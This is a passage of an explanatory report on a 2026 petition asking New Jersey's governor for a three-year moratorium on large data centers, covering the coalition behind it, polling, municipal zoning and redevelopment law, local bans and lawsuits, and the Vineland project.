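# The petition for a three-year data center moratorium in New Jersey

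## What does the petition ask for, and who is asking?

The petition for a data center moratorium in New Jersey is an online appeal to Governor Mikie Sherrill, a Democrat who took office in January 2026. Its signers want her to halt the approval and construction of large new data centers across the state for three years. The Pinelands Alliance, a conservation nonprofit in southern New Jersey, launched it in the spring of 2026, and by autumn it had close to 10,000 signatures. Sherrill has resisted the idea and signed narrower laws instead.

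A data center is a building full of computers that store data or run software, including software for training and using AI models. Engineers and regulators usually describe its size by the electricity it draws, in megawatts. A megawatt is a million watts and measures the rate of electricity use, so a building that draws one megawatt for an hour uses one megawatt-hour. 100 megawatts is enough for roughly 80,000 households, and 20 megawatts matches the use of all the homes in Montclair, a North Jersey town of nearly 40,000 people. Both comparisons come from a letter that the Alliance and its allies sent Sherrill in May 2026, published by the advocacy group Food & Water Watch (2026).

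A moratorium is a temporary halt, unlike a ban, which has no end date. Campaigners, pollsters and headline writers in New Jersey use the two words interchangeably, so a reported "ban" is often temporary.

The Pinelands, or Pine Barrens, are a region of pine forest, wetland and farmland that covers much of southern New Jersey. The Kirkwood-Cohansey aquifer, a shallow body of groundwater that supplies wells, streams and wetlands, lies beneath much of the south. The Pinelands Alliance (2018), formally the Pinelands Preservation Alliance, sponsors the statewide petition. It says its purpose is to protect and explore the Pine Barrens, and it campaigns and runs a farm and a research institute. The Pinelands already have a management plan that restricts development. Heidi Yeh, in a commentary in the Jersey Vindicator in the spring of 2026, judged the region "mostly safe" for that reason and presented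 the petition as a measure for the rest of the state.

### The text

In the Pinelands Preservation Alliance's *Petition to the Governor of New Jersey*, the signers ask Sherrill to halt the approval and construction of "new large-scale data centers" statewide for three years. They give four reasons.

The signers first argue that the newest and largest data centers need enormous amounts of energy and water. They say South Jersey is especially exposed because so much of it sits on the Kirkwood-Cohansey aquifer. They fear heavy pumping and contamination with PFAS, long-lasting synthetic chemicals found in some cooling fluids. The petition contains no figures for either danger.

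The petition also says that town officials approve many data centers "without the expertise or data" to judge the effects on power grids, aquifers and neighboring communities. Its example is Vineland, a city in Cumberland County, where it says a data center went up before anyone had assessed its environmental effects. *Data Centers Invading NJ Through Redevelopment Loophole* (Grace, 2026), written for the Alliance, adds that towns pursue these projects for tax revenue and jobs, often through redevelopment designations that avoid the usual public notice.

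This second argument matters more than its place in the text suggests, because it explains why the state should act at all. Dozens of New Jersey towns have banned data centers within their borders. If the problem is that a town cannot judge regional effects, those bans do not solve it, because a neighboring town can still approve a data center that draws on the same aquifer. Some of the officials who passed local bans see it differently. Chris Pollak, a Republican councilmember who introduced the ban in Jackson Township, told Hayes (2026), in *Nearly 100 NJ towns have banned data centers*, that a statewide moratorium "might be aggressive off the start" and that a community which wants a data center should be able to have one. But Daniel Croson, a Republican on the township committee in Warren, told Hayes that anything less than a full moratorium was too small. The disagreement is partly about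 facts and partly about whether a town's consent should be enough to allow a data center.

The third reason is the example of other states. The signers point out that legislators in at least 11 states introduced moratorium bills in 2026. In July, New York's governor ordered a one-year pause on new large data centers, which is a stronger precedent than any bill, but in September the petition page still cited only the bills.

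The petition's last argument is that a pause would take time, but a bad approval may do irreversible harm. The strength of this argument depends on how many large data centers would otherwise win approval in the next three years and how much harm the delay itself would cause. On the harm from delay, the petition only asserts that a moratorium "would not stop innovation or economic growth."

During the three years, the state would have three jobs:

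- study the combined water and energy demands of large data centers in New Jersey;
- write statewide standards for siting, noise, energy sourcing and environmental protection;
- make sure communities have a meaningful voice before anyone approves a project.

The petition does not assign these jobs to a particular agency or set deadlines within the three years. It cites Sherrill's Executive Order No. 7, which froze new state agency rules for 90 days, as a model for the pause.

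The petition also leaves open some matters that an order would have to settle, starting with size. It uses "large-scale" in the demand and "hyperscale" in the argument, and defines neither. The size threshold would change the policy considerably. According to the May letter, the utility PSE&G served 39 data centers in 2025 with a combined peak demand of 394 megawatts, an average of about ten megawatts each. A 20-megawatt threshold would exempt a new center of that average size, and a 100-megawatt threshold would exempt almost everything except projects like the 300-megawatt one in Vineland and the 250-megawatt one that the letter lists in Kinnelon.

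The petition also has no clause on projects already under way. A halt on "construction" could stop a developer who holds every permit but has not broken ground, or even one with a half-finished building. The word "new" could also exempt them both. Developers who have already committed money would raise the issue.

The petition sets no condition for ending the moratorium early. The moratorium would continue for the full three years even if the state finished its study and standards in 18 months, and it would end after three years even if the state had finished neither.

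### Dates and signatures

The petition page has no launch date. Its text links to news articles from March 2026, one of them dated March 13, so the petition dates from mid-March or later unless the Alliance revised the wording after launch. By early May, The Jersey Bee's *Pinelands Alliance urges Gov. Sherrill to place moratorium on large-scale data centers* had announced it to readers in Essex County.

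The coalition behind the letter counted nearly 7,500 signatures on May 14, according to Food & Water Watch's *60 Groups to Gov. Sherrill* (2026). The count had passed 9,000 by July 19, according to a commentary in The Jersey Vindicator, *The pause that saved the pines* (2026). On September 18 the petition page showed 9,847 signatures against a goal of 10,000. About three quarters of those people had signed by mid-May.

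Some signers may live outside New Jersey. The petition is written on behalf of "residents and supporters," and its form lets signers choose any state. Even if all 10,000 signers lived in New Jersey, they would be about one in a thousand of its residents. The count is evidence of an organized campaign, but the polls are a better guide to public opinion.

### The coalition and its letter

Two of the Alliance's partners do much of the local work. One is the Climate Revolution Action Network, a Gen Z activist group that has spent 2026 organizing for town bans. It drafted ordinance language with the Alliance and shared it with dozens of local lawmakers. Its founder, Ben Dziobek, told Hayes that the coalition contributed to nearly 40 of the bans passed by the start of September.

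The other partner is the Association of New Jersey Environmental Commissions, or ANJEC, which supports the volunteer commissions that advise towns on environmental matters. *AI Data Centers* (2026), an ANJEC fact sheet from April, suggests that commissions check whether local zoning permits data centers, recommend ordinances to exclude them or confine them to industrial land, and insist on noise studies and public hearings for any that are proposed. ANJEC's web page, also titled *AI Data Centers*, asks readers to sign the petition and to press their own towns for a ban, a restriction or a local moratorium. ANJEC does define a hyperscale center, as one with a demand of at least 100 megawatts, or at least five megawatts per 10,000 square feet of floor.

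The coalition's fullest statement is the letter, dated May 13, 2026. Jaclyn Rhoads, the Alliance's executive director, signed first. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted more than 60 environmental, labor and community groups behind it. The groups vary widely in influence. They include the New Jersey branches of the ACLU, the League of Women Voters and The Nature Conservancy, along with ANJEC and Dziobek's network, but also neighborhood groups and two small companies. One person signed for three organizations. The only unions that signed are two locals of the Communications Workers of America. No construction union did, and construction workers have the most to gain of any part of organized labor from building data centers.

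The letter and the petition make different demands.

| | Petition | Letter of May 13, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects covered | New "large-scale" data centers, size undefined | New data centers using at least 20 megawatts |
| Duration | Three years | Until protective regulations or legislation are in place |
| Work to do meanwhile | A study, statewide standards, a voice for communities | Seven specific protections |
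| Legal route | Executive Order No. 7 as a model | An executive order under emergency powers |
| Signers | Individuals from any state | Organizations |

The seven protections include rules that make data centers cover their own costs and produce their own power, that protect water supplies, and that require renewable energy. The groups also want public notice and hearings before any permit, regular audits of energy and water use, and an end to state subsidies. The last protection would remove duplicate or doubtful projects from the demand forecasts used by PJM, which operates the electric grid for New Jersey and all or part of 12 other states. Inflated forecasts can raise what customers pay to keep power plants available.

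The difference in duration could matter more than the difference in size. The petition would let builders start again after three years even if the state had written no rules. The letter would make them wait until the rules were finished, which could take months if the Legislature moved fast or drag on indefinitely if it deadlocked. That gives the state a reason to finish the rules, but anyone who wants a permanent ban would have a reason to stall them.

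Campaigners have blurred the petition and the letter. Two weeks after the letter, Food & Water Watch's *Gov. Sherrill’s Data Center Plan is Totally Inadequate* (2026) described the letter as a call for a three-year moratorium on centers over 20 megawatts. The three-year term comes from the petition and the 20-megawatt threshold from the letter, and neither document contains both. The statement also leaves open whether data centers can ever operate responsibly in New Jersey, and Dziobek speaks of a "statewide ban." The coalition evidently includes people who want time to write good rules and people who would be happy if the centers were never built.

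Sherrill's spokesperson, Darwin Pham, told Hayes in September that New Jersey Citizen Action, which had signed the letter, backed the governor's legislation, as did the Sierra Club, which had not signed. A group can support both a pause and the bills, so this doesn't prove the signers are split. In late August, Sherrill signed a law requiring data centers to report their energy and water use. Rhoads objected that reports filed after the damage is done protect nobody, and again called for a moratorium, in Food & Water Watch's *Concerned Residents and Advocates Confront Sherrill, Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium*.

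### What the polls asked

The number supporters cite most is 65 percent. It comes from a Fairleigh Dickinson University (FDU) poll of 805 registered voters, conducted by phone and text message between March 20 and 28, 2026. The university released the result on April 14, according to *N.J. voters want moratorium on data center construction, growth in energy supply* (Blackburn, 2026). *Most NJ voters want temporary halt to building data centers, poll finds* (Friedman, 2026) describes the poll as one of the first public surveys in the state on the subject.

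InsiderNJ's *FDU Poll* includes the full release and questionnaire. Respondents first heard that New Jersey generates less power than it uses, that new data centers are coming online, and that these are "thought to be vital to the future economic growth of the state." They then heard, as a fact, that lower supply and higher demand had raised their electricity bills. Next, they could say yes or no to each of four possible remedies. One was "Ban the construction of new data centers, until more power plants can be built?" Sixty-five percent said yes and 32 percent said no, with a margin of error of 3.9 points after accounting for weighting. Support was similar among Democrats (69 percent) and Republicans (61 percent).

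That ban differs from the petition's moratorium. It would last until new power plants arrive, whether that took one year or ten, and would not require a study or siting standard before it ended. It would also cover data centers of every size. The poll presented the ban only as a remedy for electricity bills, so the results don't separate voters worried about the aquifer from those who simply want cheaper power. The other three remedies were new gas, nuclear and renewable plants, and 58 percent of respondents backed at least three of the four options. Gas plants had more support than the ban, at 76 percent. Many of those who supported the ban may want more generation soon, with data centers to follow.

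The International Union of Operating Engineers, which paid for the poll's energy questions, read the poll roughly that way. FDU kept control of the wording. Greg Lalevee, business manager of the union's Local 825, took the poll to mean that data center operators must show they will not raise rates, and he expected people to be "a lot more receptive" if operators could show this. The coalition's letter reports the question accurately. The July commentary in the Jersey Vindicator was less precise. It called the registered voters "New Jerseyans" and replaced the question's reference to power plants with the end of an energy crisis.

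Later polls have found data centers unpopular even when the questions did not mention power plants. *More Than Half of New Jerseyans Say Data Center Costs Outweigh the Benefits* (2026), a Rutgers-Eagleton Poll released on October 16, surveyed 1,004 adults from September 24 to 27. Seventy-two percent opposed a data center in their own town, 64 percent opposed one in a neighboring county, and 62 percent opposed one anywhere in the state, while 30 percent were in favor. Fifty-five percent thought the costs outweighed the benefits, and 11 percent thought the reverse. The statewide figure is most useful to the petition's supporters because it shows that people do not object only to data centers near their homes.

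New Jersey Globe (2026) reported that a Stockton University poll published on October 28 found 65 percent of voters opposed to data centers in their own communities and an even split over building them elsewhere. According to the university's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, the even split concerns development nationally, so it does not contradict the Rutgers finding about New Jersey.

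None of these surveys included a question about a three-year pause. The closest thing to a choice between pausing and regulating comes from an earlier *Stockton Poll*, which Stockton University conducted among 642 registered voters from April 21 to 27. In that poll, 56 percent said they would support a ban in their own town and 22 percent would oppose one. But on the state's overall approach, 46 percent wanted to encourage development under strict energy and environmental rules, 35 percent wanted to discourage it entirely, and 12 percent wanted to encourage it with fewer rules. The statewide result appears to favor Sherrill's approach over the Alliance's, though a voter who wanted three years to get the strict rules written could have chosen either of the first two answers.

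## How do New Jersey towns approve data centers, and how do they ban them?

New Jersey leaves most land-use decisions to its 564 municipalities. A developer who wants to build a data center deals first with the town's governing body (its elected council or committee) and its planning board. The state is involved mainly through environmental permits, including those for large water withdrawals.

### The ordinary route

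A town's governing body adopts a zoning ordinance, which divides the town into districts and lists the uses permitted in each. If the ordinance permits data centers on a site, the developer prepares a site plan showing the buildings, roads, drainage and utilities. New Jersey's *Municipal Land Use Law* lets a town require planning board approval of that plan before the developer can get a building permit.

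The board holds a public hearing, and nearby property owners usually get a certified letter about it. By then the town has already decided, through its zoning ordinance, whether to allow data centers on the site. The board can ask for changes to the layout or drainage, but it has little power to reject a plan that follows the ordinance just because the neighbors don't want a data center.

If the zoning does not permit data centers, the developer can ask for a variance (an exception for one property) or ask the governing body to rezone. When a town changes a zoning district's classification or boundaries, it normally must mail notice to everyone who owns land within 200 feet of the district.

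### The redevelopment route

Supporters of the petition object mostly to a different route, which the Alliance calls the "redevelopment loophole." It runs through a 1992 law that the Legislature wrote to help towns revive run-down property. The steps, as the New Jersey Statutes' *Local Redevelopment and Housing Law* (2026) and the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Adoption of redevelopment plan* (2023) set them out, are these:

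1. The governing body asks the planning board to investigate whether an area meets the legal criteria for redevelopment.
2. The planning board maps the area and holds a public hearing. The town advertises the hearing in a newspaper once a week for two weeks, ending at least ten days beforehand, and mails notice to the owners of land inside the area.
3. The governing body designates the area by resolution and sends the resolution to the state's Commissioner of Community Affairs. The commissioner must approve it if the area lies outside the places where the state encourages development, but 30 days of silence counts as approval.
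4. The governing body adopts a redevelopment plan by ordinance. The planning board first gets 45 days to report on whether the plan fits the master plan, the town's long-range statement of its planning goals.
5. The developer applies for site plan approval under the new rules.

The fourth step has the same effect as a rezoning, because a redevelopment plan either replaces the area's ordinary zoning or adds to the uses it permits. The governing body can adopt a redevelopment plan that conflicts with the master plan if a majority of its full membership votes for it and the redevelopment plan gives the reasons.

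The criteria for designation include dilapidated buildings, abandoned factories and malls, and land that has been vacant for ten years and that private investors are unlikely to develop. A site that data center developers are competing for would have difficulty meeting that last condition. But a town can also include sound property if it needs the land to redevelop the area around it.

A town can also base the same kind of plan on an easier designation, "in need of rehabilitation." Old water and sewer lines can qualify an area, for example, and the town needs only a planning board review before it votes. *Data Center Victories* (Pinelands Alliance, 2026) argues that towns in rural South Jersey use these tools to rezone forests and farmland that nobody has ever built on. The Pinelands Alliance supports a bill, S1857/A177, that would exclude farmland from both designations.

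Once a town designates a redevelopment area, New Jersey's Long Term Tax Exemption Law also lets it accept agreed annual payments from a project's owner in place of ordinary property tax on the new buildings, for up to 30 years. The town keeps 95 percent of these payments and sends the rest to the county, whereas it has to share ordinary property tax with the schools. That gives a council a reason to choose redevelopment even where ordinary rezoning would be enough. A separate law allows five-year exemptions and abatements. Rehabilitation areas do not qualify for the long-term exemption, as a presentation by the township of Teaneck (2016) appears to note.

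A town can make a tax break conditional on a contribution to affordable housing, but the redevelopment law caps the contribution at ten cents per square foot for industrial construction and $1.50 for commercial. On a project of 1.6 million square feet, the cap is $160,000 if the town classifies the data center as industrial and $2.4 million if it classifies it as commercial.

### Does this route bypass the public?

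Grace, writing for the Alliance, says these projects "bypass standard notice requirements." The statute supports this. It exempts hearings on redevelopment plans and later amendments from every notice rule except the one for ordinary ordinances. A town can therefore add data centers to a plan without mailing notice to neighbors, though it might well have to mail notice if it rezoned the same land in the usual way. Neighbors outside the redevelopment area also get no letter when the town designates it.

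State law requires hearings on redevelopment, which contradicts, at least on paper, the petition's broad claim that towns decide "without meaningful public engagement." The planning board must hold a hearing on a redevelopment designation, where it must accept objections and put them on the record. Another hearing is required before the governing body adopts a plan. Anyone can challenge a designation in Superior Court within 45 days.

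Public hearings may not change the outcome. *Save Old York v. The Township of Chesterfield* (2024), a New Jersey Appellate Division opinion, describes a developer's proposal to put a warehouse on a former golf club of more than 150 acres in Chesterfield, Burlington County. The township committee held more than ten public meetings over about two years, though it had signed an agreement with the prospective developer on the same night it ordered the first study. A planner hired by the opponents testified that the warehouse conflicted with the township's master plan, but the committee approved it anyway. The trial judge agreed that the plan for the site was partly inconsistent with the master plan but held that the committee had the power to override the master plan, and the appeals court upheld the result. The opinion is unpublished and does not bind other courts.

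Monroe Township, in Gloucester County, is closer to what the Alliance describes. In 2025 its council added data centers to the permitted uses in a redevelopment plan for a property on the Black Horse Pike. According to *Data Center Victories*, Mayor Gregory Wolfe said that the township had advertised the meeting and that no residents came. Neighbors started paying attention months later, when they received certified letters about a hearing on January 8, 2026, for a warehouse project at the site. Those who objected to a data center that night were told they were too late. The 45-day period for challenging the area's 2024 designation had also long passed.

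The public can take part, but residents must watch the legal notices to know when. Mailing notice to neighbors before a vote on a redevelopment plan would be a simple fix. It would require a change in the statute, but not a moratorium.

The petition's other complaint, that towns cannot judge regional effects, better justifies a moratorium. The statute requires a redevelopment plan to describe any significant relationship to the master plans of neighboring towns and the county, and to the state's development plan, but it does not require an estimate of how much electricity or water a project would use. Neighboring towns get no vote under either redevelopment or ordinary zoning, so closing the redevelopment route would not solve this problem.

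### Where the Pinelands Commission has a say

The Pinelands Commission, the state agency that administers the region's management plan, can block a town's decision, but only inside the Pinelands. Its staff explained its powers in a March presentation, *AI Data Center Development and the Pinelands Regulatory Context* (2026). A town in the Pinelands must submit any zoning ordinance or redevelopment plan that permits data centers to the Commission, and the measure cannot take effect until the Commission approves it. The Commission then reviews each project twice. A developer needs a "certificate of filing" from the Commission before seeking local approval, and that approval takes effect only after the Commission has checked the final plans.

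The management plan already bars data centers from the most protected areas, and limits on industry effectively bar them from the forest and farming areas too. Substantial industrial development is allowed only in the zones called Regional Growth Areas and Pinelands Towns. By late March the Commission had received no data center applications and listed only two townships, Monroe and Manchester, that had added data centers to a redevelopment plan. Yeh put the land involved at one or two lots in each township.

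The staff concluded that no immediate action was "necessary or feasible." They wrote that the Commission has no authority to impose a moratorium and that changing its rules takes a long time. The Commission also has no power over land outside the Pinelands boundary, even where a project there would affect Pinelands water. Vineland is outside the boundary but draws on the same Kirkwood-Cohansey aquifer, as the Pinelands Alliance (2026) pointed out in its January policy notes. This gap in the Commission's authority is a better argument for state action than anything happening within the Pinelands.

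### What a ban contains

A town bans data centers by passing an ordinance that makes them a prohibited land use throughout the town. Pemberton Township, in Burlington County, passed the first such ordinance on February 20, 2026, according to the Pinelands Alliance. Harry Harper, a township councilman, said in the Alliance's *From Pinelands to Highlands* (2026) that Pemberton had been fighting warehouses for so long that a ban "just made sense." A resident had brought in a draft, and the township's lawyers polished it.

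Most towns don't need to draft their own. The model ordinance from the Pinelands Alliance (2026) is four pages with blanks for the town's name. Its main clauses do the following:

- define a data center as any facility used "primarily" for storing, managing and processing digital data, along with its equipment;
- prohibit all data centers, and any related uses, in every zone;
- require ten days' notice of the hearing to the county planning board and the clerks of adjoining towns;
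- send the draft to the town's planning board, which has 35 days to report on any conflict with the master plan;
- repeal any existing ordinance that conflicts with the ban.

The definition would exclude an office with a server room, because data processing is not the office's primary use. But it has no size threshold, so it would cover a small building full of servers. The model is therefore much broader than the petition, which concerns only "large-scale" centers. The model also has no clause on projects that already have approval.

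Warren County, in the northwest of the state, had a model ordinance before the Alliance did. James Kern, a county commissioner, developed it and sent it to all 22 of the county's municipalities in 2025. Kern said that by September 2026, 14 had adopted an ordinance and three more already had similar protections. The version ANJEC (2026) published matches the Alliance's almost word for word, including the misspelling of "designate" in the title. The definition and the prohibition are the same, but the Alliance's version adds wildlife habitat to the things a master plan protects and drops a complaint about rising taxes.

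By October, ANJEC was offering towns two more models. One, from the New Jersey Sierra Club, is a siting ordinance for towns that want to control where data centers go. The other, from the New Jersey Environmental Justice Alliance, is a moratorium, which would suit towns that want time to decide, but adopting a moratorium creates a legal problem.

### Why towns ban instead of pausing

State law makes it harder for a town to pause data centers than to ban them permanently. The New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Moratoriums; interim zoning* (2023), section 40:55D-90 of the Municipal Land Use Law, bars a town from prohibiting development while it prepares a master plan or development regulations. It also forbids moratoria on development applications unless the town shows a "clear imminent danger" to its inhabitants' health, based on a written opinion from a qualified health professional. Even then,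 the moratorium can last no more than six months.

Courts have read the prohibition broadly. West Windsor, in Mercer County, tried to pace housing construction to match the capacity of its roads. A developer argued in *Toll Brothers, Inc., vs West Windsor Township, et al* that this amounted to a forbidden moratorium. A court struck the ordinance down, according to the statement attached to *Senate, No. 2342*, a New Jersey bill that would have allowed such pacing.

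A ban avoids section 90 because it is an ordinary change to the list of permitted uses. The council can repeal it at any time, so a town that wants two years to think can ban data centers and lift the ban later. Calling the measure a pause or giving it an end date would invite a legal challenge. In March, the Alliance suggested that towns ban data centers "at least temporarily" and mentioned three years. Section 90 does not allow a town to impose a three-year moratorium on applications, which is a good reason to ask the state for one. Whether the governor has the power to grant that request is a separate legal question.

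ANJEC lists six municipalities that have still passed or proposed moratoria, including Newark and Sayreville, and says that Mercer and Warren counties have each passed a one-year moratorium. A town's moratorium on applications would be valid only with the health opinion and within the six-month limit. New Jersey counties do not zone land, so their moratoria can block little.

### How many towns have banned them

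Published counts of the bans differ widely. In early August, Hayes reported more than 25 in *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers* (2026). On August 25, Jackson Township's council voted 4 to 1 for a ban, the state's 38th according to Insider NJ's *Jackson Becomes 38th New Jersey Town to Ban Data Centers* (2026). An Alliance event notice from the same week, *Data Center Information Session* (Free, 2026), put the total at "over 50." On September 2, Hayes reported a count of 93 compiled by activists, and the Alliance and ANJEC announced that at least 109 municipalities had acted "to permanently or temporarily ban" data centers.

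The count rose by 55 in eight days partly because it picked up bans that towns had already passed. Dziobek, the activist whose network helped draft the ordinances, told Hayes that some "deep research" had turned up far more than his coalition knew about, because towns were copying their neighbors' ordinances without telling anyone. The trackers also count different things. The latest dated tally, ANJEC's from October 28, lists 122 "bans or restrictions" passed and 13 introduced, and the "restrictions" may include rules that still allow data centers in some places. *NJ mayor called data center bans 'irresponsible'* (2026), which Hayes wrote on December 2, links to the same tracker and reports more than 120 bans. That is a little over a fifth of the state's municipalities.

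Few of these towns seem to have had a data center proposal to block. Medford had received no application when its council voted unanimously for a ban in June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Asbury Park Mayor Tom Moor told Hayes the decision was "easy" because his 1.4-square-mile city has nowhere to put a data center. In Cherry Hill, where the vote was also unanimous, Mayor David Fleisher said the township should not be "a guinea pig," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Cherry Hill joins a growing list of South Jersey municipalities* (2026). The number of bans shows how widespread the opposition is, but it is a poor measure of how many projects the bans have prevented. Still, Abe Silverman, an energy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Hayes that local opposition was the biggest threat to the data center business in New Jersey.

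### What a ban cannot do

A town's ban applies only within its borders, so it cannot prevent the effects of a data center in a neighboring town. As more towns pass bans, developers have fewer places to build and turn to the towns still willing to accept data centers.

Bans are also easier to undo than they look. A redevelopment plan overrides zoning, so a future council could exempt a single site from the town's ban by adopting a plan for that site, without sending letters to the neighbors. A developer can still apply for a variance.

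Projects already under way are the hardest to ban. New Jersey generally judges an application by the rules in force when the developer submits it, and an approved site plan keeps some protection from later zoning changes. A later ban therefore has limited effect on a project like Vineland's, whose first phase was already under construction. Towns that have tried to stop projects in progress have ended up in court.

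### The lawsuits

Developers have sued at least three towns, and the most detailed record comes from Monroe. In January 2026, its planning board approved two warehouses for Hexa Builders, totaling about 1.6 million square feet. (Hexa planned to convert one of the warehouses to a data center, but the approval was only for warehouses. Hayes describes the approved project as a data center.) As McKillop recounts in *New Jersey Data Center Bans Draw a Second Developer Lawsuit* (2026), the council then asked the planning board to write standards for noise, water use and emissions, received them, and pulled them from its agenda in March. The council introduced a townwide ban on April 8, and Hexa applied that same day to turn one warehouse into a data center. The council adopted the ban on April 22. On May 12, the day before the ban took effect, the planning board held a special meeting and found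 Hexa's application incomplete.

Monroe's ban goes further than the Alliance's model. The town declared that no earlier approval gives anyone a right to a data center, and it made even applying for one a violation. Hexa sued on 20 counts, asking for more than $300 million. In one count, Hexa argues that banning data centers burdens free speech because people communicate through them. Ronald Chen, a constitutional scholar at Rutgers Law School, called this argument a long shot in Janoski (2026), *Developer challenges Gloucester County data center ban on free-speech grounds*, because a data center carries speech but doesn't produce it.

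Monroe argues that this is a local zoning dispute and that towns may change their minds. It also argues that Hexa lacked a new certificate of filing from the Pinelands Commission, without which the planning board could not treat the application as complete. That point could decide several counts. *New Jersey Data Centers at a Crossroads* (McKillop, 2026) reports that Monroe moved the case to federal court and asked the court to dismiss it, while Hexa asked to send most of the state-law claims back to state court.

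Andover Township, in Sussex County, also reversed itself. Its redevelopment plan had allowed a data center on a site the developer had pursued since 2022, the Township Journal reported. After a heated meeting in May, the township banned data centers, and the developer sued in July, calling the reversal arbitrary. Mayor Tom Walsh told Hayes that he had been "naive" about how residents would react but felt good about the town's legal position.

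In June, the township committee in Montgomery, in Somerset County, banned data centers and detention centers together. *A New Jersey Town Draws a Line Against the AI Boom* (Preston, 2026) reported that a lawyer for the owner of a 300-acre industrial tract had urged the committee not to pass the ban. The owner, E. Kahn Development, had an application pending and has since sued for $300 million. The Monroe and Montgomery cases were both still open on December 2.

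Stephen Steglik, the Democratic mayor of Mount Laurel, says he opposes a ban because it could bring such suits. He told Hayes that towns "technically cannot ban specific types of industry." Hayes also found that Steglik and a running mate had received $6,500 from Pennoni Associates, an engineering firm that works on data centers in other states. Steglik said the firm had not approached the township about building a data center.

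He probably overstates the danger. Towns often exclude uses from their zoning, and courts presume ordinances are valid unless a challenger shows they are arbitrary, capricious or unreasonable. Matthew Hale, a political scientist at Seton Hall University, thinks the bans are legally sound. Dziobek says towns have been sued only when a developer had already proposed a project, which was true in the three cases.

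But Beth McManus, a planner who advises New Jersey towns, warned that a town that bans data centers without first analyzing why they are unsuitable there could be sued and lose. The model ordinances leave towns open to this risk because their opening pages cite statewide figures on water, power and energy bills. A council that just fills in the blanks and votes has no study of its own land to show a judge. McKillop, whose firm advises both developers and towns, sees the same weakness in Monroe and Andover, where officials worked on reasonable standards and then dropped them under public pressure. If a developer wins either case, the ruling might depend on that reversal, so courts would not necessarily strike down a ban that a town passed before anyone had applied.

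### What local officials want from the state

Officials who have banned data centers in their own towns are split on a statewide pause. Croson in Warren Township, in Somerset County, supports it, while Pollak in Jackson opposes it. Pollak told Hayes that nobody had been looking to build a data center in Jackson, but that more than half of its land is pinelands or wetlands and the township should plan ahead. He wants more oversight but thinks willing towns should remain free to approve data centers, which is close to Sherrill's preference for local choice.

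Moor, in Asbury Park, takes a middle position. He doesn't think data centers are right for New Jersey, but he can imagine exceptions for places with so much land that a data center would not strain their power or water. Balvir Singh, a Democratic assemblyman whose district includes Mount Laurel, wants each town to review its zoning and decide openly, before a developer arrives, whether to permit or restrict data centers.

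In their September announcement, ANJEC and the Alliance cited the number of towns that had acted, then immediately said a three-year statewide moratorium was needed. Jackson had also acted by then, so the number doesn't measure support for a statewide moratorium.

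## What happened at the Vineland data center?

The only data center the petition names is in Vineland, about 40 miles outside Philadelphia. The developer is DataOne, led by its French chief executive, Charles-Antoine Beyney. The main tenant is Nebius, a Dutch AI infrastructure company. It will use the site to supply computing power to Microsoft under a $17 billion deal. *NJ fines data center $1 million for illegally powering facility with gas* (Hayes, 2026) calls Vineland a $17 billion project, but that is the value of the deal between Nebius and Microsoft, not the cost of the buildings. The local partner is John Ruga, who owns the concrete company Northeast Precast. He bought the land from the county, and his company is now a minority shareholder, according to the Sierra Club (2026).

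The Philadelphia public broadcaster WHYY and the Sierra Club put the project's size at 300 megawatts, while Hayes and the Pinelands Alliance put it at 350. At a town hall described in the Pinelands Alliance's *A Town Hall Too Late* (2026), Beyney said that gas engines on the site would supply 85 percent of its power, and 85 percent of 350 is just under 300. Judging only from this arithmetic, 300 megawatts may be what the site would generate and 350 what it would use. Hayes reports that 350 megawatts is more than double what the whole city uses now.

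### How the city approved it

Vineland's planning board considered the project at a special meeting on June 26, 2024. Its *Agenda Special Planning Board* (2024) listed 2.6 million square feet of data centers, an office building and a four-story garage, followed by time for public comment. The board approved the plan that summer.

In February 2025 the board voted 8 to 0 to let the developer delay merging two lots until it needed a certificate of occupancy, according to the Vineland Planning Board's *Planning Board Minutes* (2025) for February 12. The board had originally required the developer to merge the lots before it could get building permits. Construction began early that year.

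By June 2025 the original applicant had brought in DataOne and redesigned the project. The new plan cut the number of data center buildings from six to two and added three buildings for generating electricity from natural gas. The applicant expected to produce more power than the whole city was using, according to the Vineland Planning Board's *Planning Board Minutes* (2025) for June 26. Those minutes contain nothing about air emissions and no comments from the public. The board approved the redesign 5 to 0 in a meeting that took 65 minutes, including a preliminary briefing. Work on the first building was already under way, which was not necessarily improper, because the board had approved the earlier plan for the same site.

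Residents began turning up in large numbers only in late 2025, when the city council considered lending the project more than $6 million for cranes. Follow South Jersey, a local news outlet, covered the dispute in *How a Data Center Tore Vineland’s Public and Government Apart*, which the congressional campaign Winder for Congress reposted. Forty-eight people spoke at the council meeting on December 23. The council approved the loan anyway, in a batch of resolutions meant for routine business. DataOne later gave up the loan because of the outcry, but in January the city granted the company a five-year exemption from part of its property taxes.

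City officials said the project had met every legal requirement and that they had little power to change it. Council president Paul Spinelli said voting down measures like the loan could get the city sued. Mayor Anthony Fanucci told Follow South Jersey that the city could hear people's concerns and pass them on to the agencies in charge, but could not always change the result.

### Did anyone study the effects first?

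The petition's claim that construction began before any assessment of the environmental effects is close to right. In February 2026, about a year into construction, the Sierra Club said that nobody had done an environmental impact study and that the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) had granted no air permits. But the city's water utility had done a preliminary study in 2024. The utility concluded that it needed more information and called for a longer study, which the public had not seen by February 2026.

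Vineland may already have had a rule that could have required an impact study of the data center. At the same February 2025 meeting, a Catholic parish that wanted to add six parking spaces asked the planning board to waive an environmental impact statement for any wellhead protection area (the land around a public well). The Sierra Club says the data center is in a wellhead protection area too, but the waivers its developer requested that June were for sidewalks, building entrances and stormwater basins. The board may have dealt with the impact statement in 2024, the requirement may not have applied to this site, or it may have applied and nobody raised it.

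The petition overstates its case on community input. The 2024 agenda included time for public comment, and Zac Landicini, who helped found the opposition group Sustain South Jersey, acknowledged that nobody pushed back at the early planning board meetings. But he said residents received very little notice. DataOne held its first town hall on January 21, 2026, when the first phase was nearly complete. Beyney conceded at the town hall that it should have been held months earlier, before construction. He blamed his engineering background, saying, "I'm not thinking about sharing with the rest of the people."

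Even the Pinelands Alliance noticed the project late, writing in February 2026 that it had learned of it only a few months before. The project is also a poor example of the redevelopment loophole that the Alliance campaigns against, because the planning board handled it as an ordinary site plan and board members said the zoning allowed it.

### The vote on the fuel cells

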